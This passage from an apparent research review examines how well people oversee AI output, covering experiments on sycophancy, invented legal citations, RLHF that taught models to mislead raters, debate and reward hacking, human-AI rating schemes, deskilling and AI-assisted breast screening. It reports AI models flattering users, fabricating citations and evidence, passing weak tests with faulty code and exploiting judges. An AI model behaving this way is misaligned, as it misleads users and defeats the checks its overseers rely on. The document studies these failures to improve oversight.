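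Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how often a model gives way to pressure from a user. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The ordinary version had no special instructions. The "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The other two had mild or strong instructions to agree with the user. On a set of general knowledge questions without any pressure, all four were right 53% to 54% of the time. On a different set, where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the version strongly instructed to agree 8.7%. The objective instructions thus made the model much more reliable under pressure, with almost no loss of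 accuracy on the general knowledge questions.

Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one of four versions of an AI system (one ordinary, one objective and two sycophantic). On five-point scales, people trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one (an average of 3.73 versus 4.26) and were less satisfied with it (3.76 versus 4.41). The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable. In tests where 50% would be neutral, the ordinary version sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time.

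These ratings do not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no agreed right answer and the researchers measured accuracy on other tasks. The objective version may also have seemed cold, since its instructions changed its manner as well as its willingness to disagree. When another 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. The emails were simple, so frank criticism might still help with harder work.

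Training a model on users' approval can make it tell them what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that training had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That may help when users come to regret advice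 they liked, but not when they never learn that it was bad.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how agreeable advice affects people's judgement. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

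The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. Compared with people who talked to the critical AI, those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

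The imagined disputes are the better evidence that sycophancy worsens judgement, because independent readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects there were also larger, with participants rating themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right. In the live conversations, the researchers had only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. None of the experiments had a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism because, they say, participants often read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from flattery worsening people's judgement and how much from criticism improving it.

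Even so, the experiments cast doubt on two easy remedies. Telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less but did not significantly reduce its influence. Making the replies less warm and human did not reduce it either, because the endorsement itself swayed people.

A less agreeable model may still help people learn when to doubt themselves. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, participants ended up less confident in their opinion 13.9% of the time with the objective version and 3.6% of the time with the ordinary one, although this difference was not quite significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. They also cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help kept novices from correcting their misconceptions about a technical task. Novices are especially likely to need correction, and especially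 unlikely to know, when they rate an answer, that it failed to correct them.

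## Can people check what AI produces?

A person can check an AI's answer against evidence that did not come from the AI, rather than judge it by how it sounds. How hard this is depends mostly on the kind of output. A formal proof states every step in a language that a small program can test against the rules of logic, so a proof that took months to find may take seconds to check. The reader only has to make sure that it proves the statement she cares about. Running good tests on a computer program is similarly quick, but a program can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought to test. Anyone who has the source of a quotation can check the quotation by looking it up.

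Other outputs are harder to check. A doctor who wants to check a diagnosis has to examine the patient or order tests, which is much of the work of making the diagnosis. Nobody can check a forecast against the outcome until it is too late to act on the forecast. Each claim in a long report may be easy to check, but a reader would have to repeat much of the research to find out what the report left out.

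AI reduces the effort of producing work much more than the effort of checking it. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay written with AI tools, Stein points out that checking an output can easily take longer than generating it. A lawyer who writes her own brief reads the cases as she goes, so she does much of the checking while writing. When an AI system writes the brief, checking becomes a separate job that she can skip.

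### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an output contains an error, *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*p*·*d*·*L* > *c*

The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft contracts, an error in a contract costs £10,000, and a check costs £60 of a colleague's time and finds half of all errors. If 2% of drafts contain an error, a check saves 0.02 × 0.5 × £10,000 = £100 on average, so it is worth making. If only 0.5% of drafts contain an error, a check saves £25 on average and is not worth making. The break-even error rate is 1.2%.

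The rule assumes that checkers do not spoil good drafts. If they sometimes do, the firm should add the expected cost of that damage to *c*. The rule also treats a small chance of a huge loss the same as a certain small loss, so a firm that a single error could bankrupt should check more often than the rule implies.

At an error rate of 0.5%, skipping the check is reasonable each time, because checking 1,000 contracts would cost £60,000 and save £25,000. But if nobody checks them, about five of those contracts will contain an error, at a total cost of £50,000. Lawyers may not learn this from experience, since one who handles 100 such drafts has about a 60% chance of never encountering an error.

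More errors can get through when an AI becomes more reliable, because people may stop checking its work. At an error rate of 2%, the firm checks its drafts and catches half of the 20 errors in every 1,000, so ten get through. If the rate falls to 1.1%, the firm stops checking and all 11 errors get through. The firm is better off, because it saves £60,000 on checks and loses only £10,000 more to errors. A client who bears the cost of those errors is slightly worse off.

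The person who decides whether to check often bears only part of the loss from an error. Suppose the firm bears a tenth of it and the client bears the rest. Even at an error rate of 2%, a £60 check then prevents an average of £100 in losses, of which only £10 would have fallen on the firm. A fine could make the check worthwhile for the firm, but it would have to be more than £5,000 if every missed error came to light, and more than £10,000 if only half did.

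### Invented citations in court

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, complete with names, dates and quotations. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, after they cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about these decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, lists this case among court decisions about invented material.

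The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. A separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month.

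By Vaquill's count, 885 of the US entries involved people who represented themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so we can't use these counts to work out how often such filings contain invented cases. Some of the increase may come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for invented cases.

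A lawyer can check whether a case exists in a minute or two by looking it up in a legal database. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reports a New York case in which the court observed that a manual check would have exposed the false citations instantly. Suppose a lookup costs $10 of a lawyer's time and an invented case costs the lawyer $3,000, the median sum in the US lawyer cases for which Vaquill found a figure. Looking up every citation then saves money if more than one in 300 is invented, or more than one in 150 if only half of the invented ones are discovered. In the trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cases in one brief did not exist.

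A lookup does not find every error, however. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53% of them, false quotations 20%, and wrong descriptions of real cases 26%. Searching the text of a decision will expose a false quotation, but a lawyer has to read the decision to check whether a brief describes it correctly.

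Lawyers may skip even the quick check because they do not know it is needed. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a judge on an American Bar Association task force says that too many lawyers still do not understand the technology's limits. The same report mentions time pressure. But ignorance does not convincingly explain an Illinois case described in Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, in which the lawyer who used ChatGPT had published on the dangers of using AI without verification. She told the court she had known that other partners would review the brief, while the lead lawyer said he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. Adding reviewers did not ensure that the cases were checked, because none of them took responsibility for doing it.

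Other lawyers left the check to AI. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, according to The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The Straits Times describes a Louisiana case in which a clerk found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

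Courts have responded by penalizing lawyers more heavily. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that an appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each and declared that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally read and verified. Vaquill describes another court that suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. In *Flycatcher*, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Because he had repeatedly filed false citations, she also entered a default judgment against his client, who lost the case as a result.

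The number of cases has kept rising despite these penalties, although there might have been more without them. Judges have also skipped the check. In October 2026, a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose order had cited a decision that did not exist, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). A law clerk had used AI to draft the order.

### When training makes errors harder to find

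Training can also make an AI's errors harder to find, which lowers *d*. Developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to earn higher predicted ratings. If the raters cannot tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, this process rewards both.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge outputs from before and after training. In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes per answer to decide whether it was right. In the second, a model wrote programs. Ten students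 had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

| Task | Training signal | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions | general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

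The models' accuracy barely improved. When answering questions, they became better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with selective or invented evidence. Their programs more often passed the simple tests the students wrote while failing other tests.

The results for questions are better evidence about human approval than the results for programs. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. It is therefore not surprising that the trained model got past people who relied on such tests. For the questions, people had only three minutes and might have caught more of the errors with more time. The experiment shows that ordinary training can make errors more convincing to hurried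 raters, but it did not measure the size of the effect in 2026 models, which are far more capable.

Researchers have since looked for training methods that avoid this problem. One candidate is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate training reduces *reward hacking*, or earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. They also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Both experiments used AI judges, so they do not show that people would find the trained models' errors easier to spot.

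### Critiques, debates and confirmation bias

An AI system can also help a person check work by pointing out possible errors. Finding a bug in 500 lines of code might take an hour, but testing a claim that line 40 fails when a list is empty might take only a minute. A good critique therefore raises *d* and lowers *c*, while a false one makes the checker look for a flaw that is not there.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT to criticise other models' outputs, but when it found more real flaws, it also invented more. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

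Each side in a debate has a reason to criticise the other, which supporters of debate hope will make false claims harder to defend. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but gave no consistent benefit otherwise.

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Some participants chose between a true and a false claim, read a debate with three turns from each side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants talked to a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was correct half the time. Their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8%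 after).

The debate result is encouraging, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. If the debates had only made people unsure enough to guess, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, which would account for slightly more than half of the gain.

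Outside the laboratory, an AI adviser is usually right more than half the time, and people know it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that this makes checking harder. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, so someone who expects the AI to be right may look for reasons to agree with it and mistake this for checking.

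In one study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew it was right most of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

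The researchers paid at least $17.50 per question for checks that brought no gain over accepting every answer. Participants must have spoiled at least as many right answers as they corrected wrong ones. This seriously undermines the assumption that time and a search engine are enough to make people good checkers. Confirmation bias may not explain the result, however. Everyone in the randomised comparison saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, and the questions may have been too hard for non-experts to settle in 20 minutes. Testing whether confirmation bias was the cause would require a large group that did the research before seeing the answer.

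Recchia and colleagues' other study gives some support to debate. In it, 192 people discussed questions with an older model, GPT-3.5. Those who first read arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but not overall.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people talking to an AI outperformed both the AI and people working alone. Participants may have succeeded by giving their own answers when they already knew them and accepting the AI's answers otherwise. This strategy works only while people know things the AI does not, so it could stop helping as models improve.

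### Combining human and AI ratings

If seeing the AI's verdict biases people, a developer could show them its evidence without the verdict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that raters given a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate.

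The researchers built an AI rater that searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed with the majority. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

Jain and colleagues then used the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62% and the majority vote of people otherwise. People decided 280 of the sentences, about 15%. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and people on 71.3%, so total accuracy rose to 89.3%. They chose the 62% threshold because it gave one of the best results on the same sentences, which probably makes the 89.3% figure slightly too high, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

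They next tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only showing the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

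With the quotations, the accuracy of people and AI together reached 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, because the two figures come from different rounds of the study, which drew raters from the same pool. By a third round, individual raters working without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first. In that round, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. Dividing the sentences by confidence still helped, and combined accuracy was 90.3%. The evidence is therefore stronger for giving people only the difficult sentences than for any particular kind of help.

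A follow-up found that even this division may not work more widely. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including tests of whether a model was deceptive or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The majority or plurality answer from three people was right on 62.5% of items, and a Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 12.7%, so always choosing the correct answer when the two differed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. Part of that potential gain is luck, because people guessed some answers correctly.

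Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with AI. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

Help from the AI also made people less useful as checkers. When people chose from up to three answers that Sonnet suggested, they were right on 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong on its own, compared with 36.7% without help. When Gemini divided each task into smaller questions, people were right on 21.8% of the items that Gemini got wrong, compared with 36.2% without help. Most of this loss was not visible in overall accuracy, which changed by about two points or less. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the different kinds of help, which leaves some doubt about the cause. But the same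 pattern appeared when people reviewed detailed plans for unsafe actions by AI agents. They recognised 89.7% of the plans as unsafe without help, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

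## What does long use do to people's skill and judgement?

Experiments on how people check AI output rarely last more than a few hours, but a doctor may use the same AI system for years. If it is usually right, she has little reason to examine each case closely, so she is more likely to miss its next error. She also gets less practice at reaching her own diagnosis, and may eventually miss errors even when she looks carefully. If nobody tells her which errors she missed, the AI will seem more reliable than it is, which gives her even less reason to check its answers.

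A user's attention can recover as soon as someone warns her about the AI, but lost skill takes longer to rebuild. Researchers call this loss of skill *deskilling*, and they have found it much harder to measure than inattention.

### Better AI and less careful reading

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) sets out a mathematical model in which better AI leaves people with less to gain from their own effort, so a person and a very good AI can do worse together than a person and a mediocre one. To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters an algorithm's recommendations. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, according to a description quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024).

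Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and made worse judgements than recruiters with the weaker AI. Only the recruiters with the weaker AI improved as they went along. Reviewing 44 résumés is too little work to erode a professional's skill, so this is evidence about attention. But it suggests how inattention could lead to deskilling, since people learn little from cases they barely examine.

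### Colonoscopies without the AI

The most discussed evidence of deskilling among experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They looked only at examinations the doctors performed without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

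*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other changes could still explain the fall, because Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The season and the patients differed between the two periods. Statistical adjustment did not remove the fall, but it can only allow for differences that the researchers recorded. A heavier workload might also have left doctors less time to look. Critics cited by Margondai and colleagues point out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which would help to test this. The critics add that two other measures, adenomas per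 examination and detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. That weakens the case for deskilling only a little, since a study of this size could easily miss a real fall in detection of advanced growths, which are rarer.

A separate Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

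| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so the study could have missed a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also made no clear difference to these doctors' results while they had it. If they mostly ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors benefited from it, but they were still learning their job, so ordinary progress could have hidden some harm.

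The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, and cite an earlier finding that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when they use this kind of AI. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marker might search less widely in an examination without it, then return to her old habits once she stops using AI altogether. Either a loss of skill or a temporary change in habits could lead her to miss an adenoma, so a hospital that uses AI in only some examinations should worry about both.

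### Learning with AI and working without it

Beginners may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The students practised mathematics either with one of two GPT-4 tutors or without AI, and later worked alone. PsyPost reports that there were four 90-minute practice sessions.

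The first tutor, GPT Base, worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Students who had it earned 48% higher grades in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower grades once they lost access. Many had relied on it too heavily. The second, GPT Tutor, had instructions designed to protect learning, mainly by giving hints instead of the answer. It raised practice grades by 127%, and its students largely avoided the later loss, but their lead in practice did not carry over to work they did alone. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, so they had little reason to change how they used it.

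Later experiments found similar effects in adults after much shorter use. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had solved 12 fraction problems with AI then solved fewer problems and skipped more on their own than people who had never had it. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but some of those in the AI group could have stayed in by submitting the AI's answers. A second experiment dealt with this problem. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises the experiments as showing less persistence and worse unaided work in both mathematics and reading. The tests came straight after the AI was removed, so part of the effect could be temporary frustration at losing it.

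How well people do with AI can be a misleading guide to how well they will do without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game in which they competed for 64 discs. Players with AI assistance finished a round with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for players without it. The assisted players had no reliable advantage in later rounds without AI, although they rated their own success in those rounds more highly. Those who did best with AI tended to do worse without it. This does not show that AI made them worse, because weaker players may have relied on it more. Either way, assisted work could mislead an employer about how well staff would do without AI.

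Few experiments directly test people's skill at checking. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes one, lasting several weeks, in which people judged whether claims were true. AI helped while they had it, but their accuracy on new claims just after using it declined from week to week. The paper also cites a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which programmers with access to AI understood an unfamiliar code library less well than those without it. Someone who hasn't properly learned the library will find it harder to spot an AI's mistakes in using it.

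### Handing over judgement in conversation

People can also let an AI decide what they believe or value. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from Anthropic, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. The study counts a conversation as disempowering if it leads a person to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

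A transcript seldom reveals what someone values or does next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that make such an outcome more likely. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates for severe cases:

| What may be distorted | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
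| Value judgements | the user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | the user leaves decisions in many areas of life to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. Moderate or severe cases made up roughly 8% to 10% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of messages to partners or relatives, sent them, and then told Claude they regretted it. Signs that people had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that they had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, because few people come back to a chatbot to report what went wrong.

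These figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude because they depend on AI classification. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Small errors also matter more when cases are rare. If Opus wrongly rated 5 in every 10,000 conversations as severe distortions of belief, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate. Opus might also overlook faults in Claude's replies that it would make itself.

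The study offers even weaker evidence about long use, because Sharma and colleagues saw conversations one at a time and could not tell whether the same person handed over more decisions as the months passed. Among over 500,000 separate conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Users gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs up more often than average, which suggests that they often wanted Claude to decide.

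### When lost skill matters

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it again. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They think generative AI might have a different effect because it can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but they regard this as a hypothesis with little support so far.

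*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows how an organisation could get into trouble by reasoning that practice without AI is a waste if the AI is always available and always better. In the paper's model, staff check work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The organisation pays for practice and training only as far as they reduce its expected costs. The results below come from a simulation with assumed rates of learning and forgetting.

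| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| less informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| more informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the better checker, the organisation keeps no routine practice. It still misses fewer errors over the long run, 8.8% compared with 15.0%, even though the checker is out of action about a fifth of the time. On average, letting the skill lapse is therefore justified. On these figures, it would not be if errors were about 2.7 times as common or as harmful during outages, unless the organisation prepared by keeping more practice. Gan and Gan note that errors could well be more common then, for example when one change to a program both disables the checker and introduces new faults.

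Retraining staff after an outage begins may be too late. If they lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, then to stay good enough until it does, they would need to start with 37% more skill than the work requires. An organisation that can postpone decisions needs less spare skill. It can also tell staff to flag anything doubtful. In the simulation, letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20% raised the share of errors caught at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6%.

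Unfamiliar cases are harder to prepare for, because the AI may keep giving answers with no warning that a case is beyond its ability. Its better average record does not help if it is wrong about the case at hand. Staff have to notice the problem themselves, and the skill they need for that may be the kind that fades first. Gan and Gan cite simulator evidence that pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

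A further problem is that supervisors provide no independent check if they can judge the AI's work only by asking the AI. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that it does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. Spatola (2026) warns public agencies about this risk in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. In his own research, people given direct answers relied on AI more over time and then missed even obvious errors.

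Individual workers may not be able to prevent skill loss by practising on their own. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that people who do not use AI tools will fall behind those who do. The US nuclear regulator makes practice compulsory. Reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they return. The US aviation regulator only encouraged airlines, in 2013, to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

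A hospital could similarly require doctors to perform some colonoscopies without AI and track how many growths they find. Where the AI helps, however, doctors would miss some growths that they would have found with it. Practice on recorded examinations would avoid this harm, but the hospital would have to test whether it keeps doctors equally good at finding growths in real patients.

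## Where has shared decision-making improved results in practice?

Most of the experiments described so far used written cases, stored images or a simulated AI. In breast screening in Sweden and primary care in Kenya, researchers instead randomly assigned real patients or clinicians to groups with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit from medical AI in breast screening and colonoscopy. In Sweden, radiologists using AI found more cancers with far fewer readings. In Kenya, clinicians using AI made fewer errors, according to doctors who reviewed their notes, but a later trial did not find better outcomes for patients.

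### Breast screening in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the second reading finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. It also doubles the number of readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI system called Transpara could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

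Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and about a tenth of examinations receive each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marks suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read the image before switching on the marks. For the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, they were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

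Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read. Because the same radiologists read for both groups, differences in their skill cannot easily explain the results.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
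| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | about 82 | about 93 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost no change in false alarms. The trial counted readings rather than hours, so the saving in time could be larger or smaller than 44%.

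Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which are not detected at screening but are diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. They had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so AI-supported reading narrowly met that criterion.

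A summary on the news site ecancer goes further, reporting that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That is the best single estimate, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance, as the expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* acknowledges.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been discovered in that time. Some may have been caught early, which is the purpose of screening, while others may never have needed treatment. The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of the extra *in situ* cancers were of the highest grade, and none of the increase came from the lowest.

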